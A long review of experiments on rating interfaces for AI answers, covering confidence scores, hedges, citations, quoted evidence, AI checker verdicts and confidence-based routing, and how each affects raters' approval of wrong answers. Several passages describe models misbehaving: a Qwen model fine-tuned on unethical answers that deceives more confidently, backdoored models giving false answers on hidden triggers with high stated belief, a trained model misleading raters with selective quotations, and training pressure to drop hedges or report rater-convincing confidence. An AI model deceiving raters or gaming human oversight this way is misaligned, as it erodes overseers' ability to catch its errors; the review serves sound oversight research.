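One test puts models under pressure to mislead without asking them to. On this test, deceptive answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B averaged 0.35 for belief and 0.56 for commitment, while its other answers averaged 0.81 and 0.74. Low belief identified the deceptive answers with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.73 for low commitment. An interface that asks the model for its confidence should therefore ask about belief, meaning how likely the answer is to be true.

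Commitment seems closer to what readers respond to. In one task, student volunteers rated how confident 231 answers sounded, and their ratings correlated modestly (0.32) with the model's reported commitment. In another, students saw two deceptive answers to the same prompt and chose the one "more likely to influence your own thinking or decision". They chose the higher-commitment answer in 37 of 47 cases, after Asad and colleagues excluded four ties and 13 pairs with equal commitment.

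The students saw no confidence figures, so this task didn't test the effect of showing them. It also didn't test whether students could tell honest answers from dishonest ones, because neither answer in a pair was honest. One answer in each pair came from the original Qwen model and the other from a version trained to give unethical answers, so they may have differed in more than how sure they sounded. But the result fits other evidence that readers tend to favour the answer that sounds surer.

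Raters can't depend on low belief scores to warn them of false answers either. The researchers also tested models that others had trained to give false answers when a prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models gave their false answers average belief scores of 0.84 and 0.87, which would have given a rater good reason to approve them.

### Training on ratings can remove the hedges

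Even if hedges help raters, training on the raters' verdicts may teach the model to stop hedging. People in Kim and colleagues' experiment were less willing to use the AI that said "I'm not sure", although they were more accurate with it. If raters also mark hedged answers down, the reward model will learn to do the same.

Even if raters chose the firmer of two otherwise identical answers only 60% of the time, the model could earn extra reward by dropping the hedge from every answer, right or wrong.

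Training on ratings may discourage hedging most where hedges are most useful. If a hedge prompts raters to check an answer, they will find more of the errors in hedged answers, so a model that hedges a wrong answer is more likely to lose reward than one that states it firmly.

None of these experiments trained a model on ratings of hedged and unhedged answers, so the size of the effect is unknown. But Asad and colleagues showed that a model can come to answer more firmly without being trained on confidence. After they trained Qwen on nearly 22,000 unethical answers, the share of its deceptive answers that showed high commitment rose from 5% to 40% on one test, while its average belief hardly changed.

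A developer could reduce the pressure by removing hedges from the text before raters compare answers and showing the model's confidence separately. The model would still need an incentive to report that confidence honestly. One option is to penalise it by (p − y)², where p is its stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For answers that are right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 if the model states 70% and 0.25 if it overstates its confidence at 90%.

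This works only if y comes from a gold label. If y is the rater's approval and raters approve 90% of these answers, the average penalty is 0.09 for stating 90% and 0.13 for stating 70%. The model would then learn to report how likely it is to convince the rater.

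## Do citations make raters more accurate or only more trusting?

Citations can make raters both more accurate and more trusting. In the clearest experiment, links to good sources reduced people's approval of wrong answers from 78% to 68%, but also made people more confident in verdicts that were still mostly wrong. Most other studies measured trust, votes or perceived accuracy, not whether people caught errors. Those studies suggest that people give an answer credit for having citations without checking whether the citations support it.

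A rater can use a citation to check a claim against its source, or treat it as a sign of quality without opening it. That shortcut would be reasonable if right answers reliably had better citations than wrong ones, but a model can attach a link to any sentence.

### Supported is not the same as true

A source supports an answer if it contains the same information. The answer can still be false, because the source may be wrong. The table shows the possible combinations of support and truth for the question of how many moons Mars has.

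| Answer | What the linked page contains | True? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | The number two | Yes | Yes |
| Two | A history of telescopes | Yes | No |
| Three | The number three, by mistake | No | Yes |
| Three | The number two | No | No |

A rater who opens the link will catch the wrong answer if the page gives the right number. If the page repeats the mistake, opening it makes the rater more likely to approve.

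It is easier to judge whether a source supports an answer than whether the answer is true, because the rater needs only the answer and the source. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) split the judgement into two steps. Raters first see the answer and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and say whether all the information in the answer is "interpretable", meaning that they can tell what it claims. "He was 25 years old" passes if the user has just asked how old George Harrison was when an album came out, but fails if nothing shows who "he" is.

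If the answer passes, the source appears and raters say whether it supports everything in the answer. The instructions suggest putting "according to the news article" in front of the answer and asking whether the result is accurate. Raters should answer "no" if even one detail is unsupported or misleading.

Rashkin and colleagues hid the source at first because raters who can see it tend to be forgiving: they can use it to fill in whatever the answer left unclear, then judge the answer as if it had included those details. They found that hiding the source was crucial for keeping raters strict about clarity. When they tested 200 answers from one small model, only 43% were clear enough to pass, and the source supported 83% of those.

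Even a yes-or-no question about whether a source supports an answer can take some work. In one example, the source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the answer gives the trilogy's total as 558. A rater has to add up the times and know that these films make up the trilogy. The procedure also leaves the quality of the source to a separate check, so raters can still approve a false answer that matches a false source.

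### Useful-looking answers with poor citations

A similar procedure revealed problems that did not show up in a general rating. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) tested four search engines that wrote answers with citations. They sent 1,450 queries to each and hired 34 online workers to judge the results. The workers first rated how fluent and useful an answer was, then checked its sentences against the pages it cited.

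| Search engine | Usefulness (1–5) | Sentences with full support | Citations that support their sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |

The workers gave the answers an average usefulness rating of 4.50 out of 5, yet they found full support for only 51.5% of sentences. About a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to. The products tested date from early 2023, and current ones may do better. But the same workers who had just rated the answers useful noticed the missing support once the task required them to check for it.

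The engines with the least accurate citations also had the highest usefulness ratings (the correlation between citation accuracy and usefulness was −0.96). The correlation comes from only four engines, whose usefulness ratings differed by less than 0.3 points, so it is weaker evidence than its size suggests. It also doesn't show that bad citations made answers seem useful. Liu and colleagues suggest that some engines, especially Bing Chat, copied sentences from the pages they cited. Copying makes citations accurate, but the copied text may not answer the question.

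### Do people give credit for citations they haven't checked?

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each on any subject. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see zero, one or five citations. These were bracketed numbers that people could hover over to see the web address. For some people, the citations linked to relevant search results, while for others the links came from earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

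Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Having any citation made a statistically significant difference, but having five instead of one did not. Because the researchers assigned citations at random, the answers with citations should have been no more accurate than the rest. Nobody scored the answers as right or wrong, so the study can't show how much of the extra trust went to wrong answers.

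Ding and colleagues' data only weakly support the claim in their abstract that even random citations increased trust. In their statistical model, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but random citations raised it by 0.27 points less, a gain of about 0.13 over no citations. With roughly a thousand ratings in each group, a gain that small could easily be due to chance. The researchers also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all their results look more certain than they are.

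People also trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, and the reason for this is unclear too. They had to hover over a citation number to see that the source didn't match, and they did so for only about one answer in ten. Even when people checked a random citation, their trust in the answer averaged 7.55, and a drop to that level is too small to explain the difference between the groups. Their trust in later answers did not fall significantly either.

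Citations are also associated with votes. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes from visitors to a public website, who compared answers from two models with web search. The answers contained clickable citations, and voters could pick either answer, a tie or "both are bad". The researchers then added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the chance that answer 1 wins became:

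σ(r₁ − r₂ + βx)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the general strengths of the two models, x is the difference in the number of citations on a standardised scale, and β measures how strongly votes follow that difference. The estimate for β was 0.209, so if two models are equally strong, an answer with a one-unit advantage in citations wins about 55% of the time. For length, the figure was 58%.

For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported its claim. Votes rose almost as much with the number of irrelevant citations (β = 0.27) as with the number of supporting ones (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. The irrelevant citations often linked to pages on a related subject or were attached to claims that went slightly beyond the source, so voters would have had to read the page to notice the mismatch.

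Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. An answer that makes more claims probably has more citations of every kind, and voters may have liked the claims rather than the citations. The answers had no correctness labels, so the votes don't show whether citations led anyone to choose a false answer. Training on such votes could still teach a model to add citations whether or not they are relevant.

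Source icons had no clear effect on accuracy ratings when people judged a single answer they could not check. In the large screenshot experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants who saw source icons under the answer but could not open them rated its accuracy at 3.79 out of 5 on average. This did not differ significantly from the ratings of people who saw a confidence sign or no sign.

### What happens when people can open good sources?

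The most direct evidence on false approvals comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). They asked 308 people eight hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI system, and half of these answers were wrong.

The AI's answer appeared alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links, or with both. Each participant saw all four versions. They could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web. Participants then gave their own answer, which counted as approving the AI's answer if the two matched. In the table, d′ and c come from the published averages.

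| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Two of the d′ values are below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong. The wrong answers therefore looked more plausible than the right ones.

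Links alone reduced false approvals by 10 points and raised approvals of right answers by 6. People got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their leniency hardly changed. Explanations mainly made people more lenient. Adding links to an explanation reduced false approvals by 6 points, which only brought them back to about the level for an answer with neither.

Even with links, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, links raised the share of people who answered correctly from 22% to 32%, but average confidence also rose, from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. People also spent longer on these questions (1.39 minutes instead of 0.89).

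This benefit depends on the quality of the sources. All the links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate even when the AI's answer was wrong, so a rater who opened one could often see that it contradicted the AI. Links to pages that repeated the mistake would probably have increased false approvals. The links were the only way to check an answer, so they might help less if raters can use a search engine.

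People who opened links caught more errors but still missed most of them. They approved 63.0% of wrong answers when they opened at least one link, 75.8% when they opened none, and 80.5% when the answers had no links. People chose when to click, so some of the gap between opening and not opening links may reflect differences between careful and hurried people.

It is harder to explain why unopened links would help. If everyone would have done equally well without links, nearly half of the improvement came from cases in which the person opened none. Chance may account for some of this, or people may have learned something from the web addresses. Twenty-nine participants treated links as a mark of quality, writing that they had gone against the AI when it gave no sources.

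Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People approved 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The comparison covers few questions, and the researchers had not added the contradictions deliberately. But it fits Wen and colleagues' account, in which a model became more misleading after training partly because its output no longer contained contradictions.

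### How often do people open the links?

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time. Logs of what people do on screen show much less checking.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, recorded how 12 undergraduates used nine chat systems. They asked the students to judge the accuracy of the answers but did not mention the references. Most systems showed a preview when a user hovered over a reference, and the students hovered more often than they clicked. The students were usually satisfied with the answers, even from systems with less accurate references.

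| Study | What counted as checking | How often people checked |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Clicking on a link | 26% of answers with links |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicking on a reference | About 12% for the most-clicked system |
| Ding and colleagues | Hovering to see the address | 10% of answers with citations |

People varied widely around these averages. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. A project could use similar logs of link clicks to find raters who never open them.

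The setting also matters. Before the main experiment, the same researchers watched 16 people use ChatGPT and talk through their reasoning. The participants clicked on sources 64% of the time, perhaps because someone was watching. Paid raters who know a supervisor reviews their work might also check sources more than the table suggests, but none of these studies tested that.

Explanations may discourage people from checking sources. When the AI was wrong, people opened links for 28% of answers without an explanation and 22% of answers with one. The overall effect of explanations on clicking could be due to chance (p = 0.086). Kim and colleagues suggest placing the sources above the explanation, so that people notice them before the explanation satisfies them.

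### A link, a quotation or a required question

If raters seldom open links, a project can put the relevant passage on the screen instead. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes an experiment in which people checked AI-generated answers that contained known errors. They had either the full source document, passages picked from it by a keyword search, or an AI's explanation of whether the source supported the answer. People judged the answers about as well with the passages as with the full document, and they worked faster. The AI's explanation also saved time, but people relied on it too much and became less accurate.

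This experiment suggests that quoted passages make checking easier, but not that they help people catch more errors than the full document does. This could still matter for raters who would otherwise check nothing. Chatbot users interviewed by Warren and colleagues also suggested quoted excerpts, which they thought would take less effort to check and make invented claims easier to spot.

Developers used human preferences to train early models such as WebGPT (2021) and GopherCite (2022), both mentioned by Liu and colleagues, to support their answers with evidence. But a model that chooses its own quotations may pick real sentences that only seem to support a wrong answer, as the model trained by Wen and colleagues sometimes did. Software that copies passages from the source can prevent invented quotations. Showing the surrounding text, or letting a separate search choose the passages, would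 make selective quotation harder.

A project can also require raters to record whether the source supports the answer. The table compares this with the other two designs.

| Design | What the rater has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Open a page and find the relevant part | Most raters leave it unopened |
| Quoted passage | Read a few lines beside the claim | The passage may be misleading out of context |
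| Required yes-or-no question on support | Compare the whole answer with its source and record a verdict | It takes time, and the source may be wrong |

The workers hired by Liu and colleagues took about four minutes to rate an answer and check all its citations, and earned $1 per answer. That is affordable for a sample of answers but expensive for a large training set. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned raters to these three designs and compared their false approval rates, so the case for the required question rests mainly on the missing support those workers found.

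If a project approves every answer supported by its cited source and rejects the rest, it will approve wrong answers that match a bad source and reject right answers with a poor citation. If it instead asks raters separately whether the answer is correct and whether the source supports it, the developer can penalise a bad citation without teaching the model that a correct answer was wrong.

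## Should an AI assistant show the rater evidence, reasoning or a verdict?

Showing evidence alone has the best support. In two fact-checking experiments, people who saw relevant quotations or passages did better than unaided people when the AI was right, and no worse when it was wrong. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, so they missed more of its mistakes. The advantage of evidence is modest, though, and in one study it disappeared once raters had practice.

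A citation usually comes from the model that wrote the answer. A project can also have a separate AI assistant check the answer. The rater might then see the evidence the assistant found, its reasoning about that evidence, or its verdict on whether the answer is right.

### One fact-checker, ten screens

Jain and colleagues compared these options using 1,918 sentences from Google Gemini's answers to users' questions in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and the researchers treated their majority verdict as the correct label.

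The researchers trained a newer version of Gemini to check one sentence at a time. It splits the sentence into claims, searches the web, copies useful quotations, explains how they relate to each claim, and rates the sentence accurate or inaccurate. For the claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, it might quote one page that gives an adult's daily need as 40 mg and another that lists 58.8 mg in 100 g of strawberries. Software confirmed that every quotation matched the search results, so the checker could not invent quotations.

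The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence, threw out badly formatted results and took the majority rating. They defined its confidence as the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority. Overall, the checker matched the gold label on 87.7% of sentences, while online workers without help averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the checker's accuracy was only 60.5%.

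The main comparison covers those 280 sentences. Ten separate groups of about 70 online workers rated them, and everyone could also search the web.

| What the group saw | Search results | Quotations | Reasoning | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | – | – | – | – | – |
| Search results only | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Evidence | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Reasoning without a verdict (two groups) | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | One group |
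| Reasoning with a verdict (two groups) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | One group |
| Verdict alone | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Verdict and confidence | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Two outputs with opposite verdicts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |

Showing raters evidence was the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023). A figure caption gives the starting accuracy as 69.3%, but the appendix statistics and the split results below fit 67.3%. Nine kinds of help were each compared with no help, and there is roughly a one in five chance that at least one would look this good even if none worked, so this result would be weak evidence on its own.

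The split by whether the checker was right is more informative. The 45% in the table is a calculation from the other figures.

| What the group saw | All 280 sentences | Checker right | Checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Reasoning with a verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

Showing raters the AI checker's evidence helped when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The quotations in the evidence could still be useful when the checker's conclusion was mistaken, because a rater could read them and reach a different one. Showing its reasoning and verdict helped more when the checker was right, but when it was wrong, people did much worse than they would have alone (p < 0.001), even though the screen warned them that the AI's output could be misleading.

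Adding a confidence score to the reasoning and verdict changed little. Accuracy was 84% when the checker was right, and the harm when it was wrong was similar to that without the score. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also did statistically significant harm. The harm from a verdict alone was not statistically significant, but the result was close enough to the usual cut-off that a verdict alone may not be any safer.

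Search results without selected quotations made no clear difference, perhaps because people had to do most of the reading themselves. The two opposing outputs didn't help either, which is relevant to research on AI debate.

### Why the gains and losses from a verdict cancel out

The checker was right on 60.5% of these sentences. Showing raters its reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy on those sentences by about 15 points, which adds about 9 points to their overall accuracy. It lowered their accuracy on the other 39.5% by about 16 points, which subtracts 6 or 7 points overall. The net gain was 2.5 points, too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance.

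That balance depends on how often the AI is right. If the effects stayed the same size, raters would be more accurate overall with reasoning and a verdict than with evidence once the checker was right more than about 74% of the time. A team that tested both screens on ordinary sentences, where this checker was right 88% of the time, might therefore prefer the verdict. Its raters would then be more accurate on average but catch fewer of the checker's mistakes than they would with evidence.

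*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an older experiment that fits this arithmetic well. In it, 80 online workers judged claims that other people had written to fool fact-checkers, half of which were true. One group saw ten passages from Wikipedia. Another saw a short explanation by ChatGPT, which had read the same passages and stated whether the claim was true. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time.

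| Shown with the claim | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | All claims | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 59% | Not given here |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 73% | 2.5 |
| Explanation with a verdict | 87% | 35% | 74% | 1.0 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | Not given here | 2.7 |

Passages and explanations led to similar overall accuracy, and explanations took less than half the time. But people who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who saw neither. From these figures, explanations lead to higher overall accuracy than passages only if the AI is right more than about 70% of the time, which is close to the 74% for Jain and colleagues' checker.

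Showing both eliminated the time saving. When ChatGPT was wrong, people shown both were also less accurate than people shown only passages, although this difference is uncertain because each group had only 16 people.

Si and colleagues also read the reasons people gave for their verdicts. When people correctly rejected a wrong explanation, their most common reason (41%) was that the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim about the judge Charles Evans Hughes false, then gave a place of death and a burial place that matched the claim.

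### Were the extra mistakes false approvals?

Neither experiment answers this question. Jain and colleagues split their results by whether the checker was right, but do not report them separately for true and false sentences, even in the appendix.

The checker was wrong on about 110 of the 280 sentences. The published figures could be the same whether most of those errors were true sentences called inaccurate or false sentences called accurate. In the first case, most of the harm from the checker's verdicts would have been wrongful rejections, and in the second, false approvals. That difference would matter a lot to a developer who trains on the ratings. Si and colleagues also pool the two kinds of mistake.

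The accuracy figures also don't distinguish raters who approved a false sentence from cautious raters who said they couldn't assess it. Jain and colleagues counted "unsupported" and "disputed" as verdicts of inaccurate, but counted "can't confidently assess" as a mistake whether the sentence was true or false.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* compared full documents, quoted passages and AI explanations in an experiment where 162 people judged 15 short answers about three articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. With that share, the published average accuracy and overall approval rates are enough to calculate how often people approved correct answers and wrong ones. The false approval rates below are calculated this way.

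| Shown with the answer | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | d′ | c | Seconds per correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 2.0 | −0.35 | 46 |
| Three passages | 84% | 19% | 1.9 | −0.07 | 33 |
| AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 1.8 | −1.16 | 25 |

People with an AI explanation approved three times as many wrong answers as people with passages. They also approved nearly all the right ones, so d′ was about the same in all three groups. The explanation mainly made people far more lenient. Passages made them somewhat stricter than the full article did, perhaps because people rejected answers that three paragraphs could not fully confirm.

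The 60% probably overstates the harm that an honest assistant would do. The researchers prompted the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. The AI still objected to some wrong answers. An assistant that tried to judge whether each answer was right would have objected more often, but its mistaken approvals could be just as persuasive.

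In another respect, the design may understate the problem, because a real project would have to use the kind of raters the researchers screened out. They excluded responses to articles where people had hardly opened the supporting material, and replaced participants who did this repeatedly.

The explanation also made people trust the AI that had written the answers more. They rated it 5.4 out of 7 for trust, compared with 4.3 for people with passages and 4.1 for people with the article. But they trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the passages or the article, so asking raters whether they trust the assistant would not have revealed the problem.

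### A verdict with the evidence one click away

A project that still wants to show a verdict could make the evidence easy to open. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested a screen like this with 208 people, who each saw an AI's verdicts on eight claims. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Each verdict came with the AI's certainty as a percentage and two evidence documents that people could click to open. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the third had no real explanation.

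For each claim, people chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. They used 39% of wrong verdicts when they had an explanation of the verdict, 32% when they had an explanation of its certainty, and 36% when they had neither. These differences could be due to chance.

Explanations did reduce how much of the evidence people read. The figure was 83% without an explanation and 55–57% in the groups that saw one, though the paper describes it both as the share of evidence documents people opened and as how often they opened all of them. Some people evidently treated the explanation as a summary of the evidence. Others compared the two and used the mismatches to spot the AI's mistakes, which may be why the groups that read less did not accept measurably more wrong verdicts.

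This result doesn't show that verdicts are safe when they appear with evidence. Every group saw a verdict, so the experiment can't measure the harm from showing one. Participants could also choose "do more research", which is an easier way to express doubt than calling a claim false, and many rating tasks don't offer that option. Jain and colleagues' raters had quotations and search results alongside the reasoning and verdict, and they still followed the checker's mistakes.

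### Practice and bonuses

Jain and colleagues later ran another wave of their study with the same pool of workers, who had by then practised on this task and similar ones. Without help, these workers averaged 74.1% on the 280 doubtful sentences, up from 67.3%. Showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them reasoning with a verdict and a confidence score lowered their accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

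Experienced raters had probably learned to find good sources themselves, so the checker's quotations added little. A wrong verdict was also more likely to make their answers worse, because they were more likely to have been right without it. The pool of raters may also have changed, if weaker workers were less likely to come back. Whatever the reason, a team that tests an assistant on new raters may be measuring a benefit that will disappear within months.

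The researchers also tested whether paying for accuracy makes people more careful with AI help. Workers who got at least 80% of their ratings right received a bonus equal to their hourly pay. Without AI help, bonuses made no clear difference to overall accuracy, but raised accuracy on the sentences that the checker got wrong from 61% to 67%, which was only just statistically significant.

Bonuses that doubled hourly pay did not get people to check persuasive verdicts thoroughly enough. When the checker was wrong, people who saw its reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than people who had the same bonus and no help. The assisted groups with bonuses worked a week later than the others, which weakens the comparison.

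People spent longer on each sentence with any of the assistants than without help, and longest with search results alone. This differs from the two experiments in which people worked faster with explanations than with passages, probably because unaided workers in this study could do a quick web search or none at all.

### Sending only doubtful answers to people

Jain and colleagues chose the 280 sentences because they wanted to combine two kinds of rater. Their system accepts the checker's rating when its confidence is above 62% and asks people about the rest. The checker acts as an AI judge for 85% of the sentences, and people handle the 15% on which it does worst.

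| Who rated the 280 doubtful sentences | Accuracy on those sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| The checker | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People without help, by majority vote | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| People with evidence, by majority vote | 84.5% | 91.3% |

Combining people with the checker beat using either alone. People only had to be better than the checker on the sentences where it was unsure. This requires a confidence score that picks out the checker's likely mistakes, and people whose mistakes are not concentrated on the same sentences. Both conditions held here. As the checker's confidence dropped, people's accuracy fell less steeply than the checker's.

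Evidence may explain only part of the 91.3%. The people in the first wave, who had no help, were new to the task. Those in the evidence wave had often taken part before, and their individual accuracy was already 75.1%, higher than that of the first evidence group. When the researchers later compared practised raters with and without evidence, it added almost nothing, with routing reaching 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without it. This comparison is fairer because both groups had the same number of votes per sentence, but that number was lower than in the earlier wave, so the figures are not directly comparable with 91.3%.

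The researchers also chose the 62% threshold because it worked best on these same sentences, and they didn't test it on a separate set, which slightly inflates the result. The improvement is unlikely to depend on that exact threshold, since a range of values below 74% also beat the checker alone.

With routing, a false sentence never reaches a person if the checker is confident that it is accurate. From the published figures, the checker made about 125 mistakes on the sentences it kept, and people who were shown evidence made about 43 on the sentences routed to them. Roughly three quarters of the remaining mistakes were therefore on sentences the raters never saw, so no change to their screen could have prevented them.

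### Showing two answers, or handing out parts of the problem

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,886 questions on science, facts, logic puzzles and long texts, along with transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. They compared people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Participants answered the questions themselves instead of approving or rejecting an answer, so the results are only indirect evidence about false approval.

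The researchers tested two kinds of help on questions where the model was least confident. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. The second answer was meant to remind them that the first might be wrong. In the other, the model split the question into subtasks and answered them, and people worked on those where its confidence was below 80%. The model then combined all the answers into a final one.

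| Help | All 122 questions | Model right (46) | Model wrong (76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two most likely answers | 38.3% | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 26.3% | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Showing two answers helped significantly on questions the model got right (p = 0.006) but not on those it got wrong. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. They also tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

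Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. It wasn't over-reliance by the test that Jain and colleagues used, because people did no worse with the suggestions than without them on the questions that the model got wrong. The suggestions only failed to help. Those questions were also much harder for unaided people, and Xu and colleagues tested the two gains separately rather than against each other. The evidence that people relied too much on the suggestions is therefore suggestive at most.

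Subtasks produced no such imbalance, but no overall gain either. The paper's main text attributes the balance to people not seeing the model's answers, but the interface, as the paper describes it, showed them the model's proposed answer and confidence for every subtask. A more likely reason is that people had little influence on the result, because the model sent them only a fifth of the subtasks and wrote the final answer itself.

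The subtask method also gave the wrong answer on all 17 questions about deceptive assistants, a failure that the average obscures. In one transcript, an AI gardening tutor tried to get a user to click a suspicious link. The model divided the conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Guessing "yes" or "no" should have been right some of the time, so the method probably wasn't addressing the question at all.

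Without those 17 questions, accuracy was about 25% with no help, 31% with subtasks and 33% with two answers. Subtasks helped with questions that required several facts a person could look up separately. They helped even more with long stories, but there the model sent people almost nothing, so the gain came from the model's own work. Anyone who divides up a rating task should make sure that one of the parts is still the question the rater has to answer.

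### Why routing worked in one study and barely in the other

Xu and colleagues also tried routing by confidence, which raised accuracy only from 68.9% for the model alone to 69.3%. The model was wrong and the majority of people were right on 8.9% of the questions, so a system that always chose correctly between the two would have reached about 78%.

The model's confidence could not be used to identify those questions. On the deception transcripts, it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (an AUC of about 0.5), so recalibrating it would not help. Even where the model was least confident, it beat people by 38% to 28%, whereas in Jain and colleagues' study people did better on the sentences the model was unsure about.

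That difference also matters a great deal in earlier research. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
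| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI help usually improved people's performance, but people with AI tended to do worse than whichever of the two was better alone. One experiment used the same screen for three tasks. In the task with bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with AI 90%. In the task with fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI again 73%, and people with AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This skill mattered in more than 95% of the systems, where a person made the final decision.

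Routing tries to create the favourable case by giving people only the items on which they are likely to do better than the AI. It worked for Jain and colleagues because such items existed and the checker's confidence was enough to identify them. As models improve, there will probably be fewer of these items, and Xu and colleagues' results suggest that confidence alone may not be enough to identify them.

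The meta-analysis found no significant difference between systems that showed explanations or confidence and systems that did not, and Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers should pay less attention to these features. That advice seems too strong for rating interfaces. Jain and colleagues also saw almost no change in average accuracy when they added reasoning and a verdict, even though people became much better on some sentences and much worse on others. An analysis of average performance can't detect such a change. The pooled experiments also varied enormously, and only three divided a task into parts for people and AI in advance, so the average is weak evidence about subtasks.

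### Do the results apply to code and reasoning?

The case for showing raters evidence instead of a verdict comes almost entirely from fact-checking tasks. Evidence is especially useful there because a quotation from a reliable page exists independently of the AI's conclusion, and a rater can often tell in a few seconds whether it matches the answer. A step in a mathematical argument has no such independent source, so an assistant that shows the step is already showing its reasoning.

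The advantage of passages may already weaken in harder fact-checking. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, people given the full article, passages or an AI explanation were about equally accurate on simple answers such as a place name. On lists and summaries, which had to be compared with several parts of an article, those with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with an AI explanation. They also seemed to do better than those with passages, though that difference could be due to chance. A long chain of reasoning is more like those summaries than like a place name.

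On Xu and colleagues' 12 graduate-level science questions, the majority of unaided people were right on six, but the subtask method was right on only one. For some questions, the model answered every subtask confidently without human input and still combined the answers into a wrong one. Many of the questions required people to consider several constraints at once, so checking each part separately could miss the error. Twelve questions are too few to support a general conclusion, but the same failure could plausibly occur in other reasoning tasks, such as a long proof.

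Code is an intermediate case. The nearest equivalent of a quotation is a test result, which shows the rater the input, the program's output and the expected output, so the rater doesn't have to rely on the AI's opinion. An assistant could supply such tests and leave out its verdict, but it would have to choose tests that could expose a fault. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment ran their own tests and still approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs, because the programs passed the simple cases the students tried.

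## Do AI-written critiques help raters catch wrong answers?

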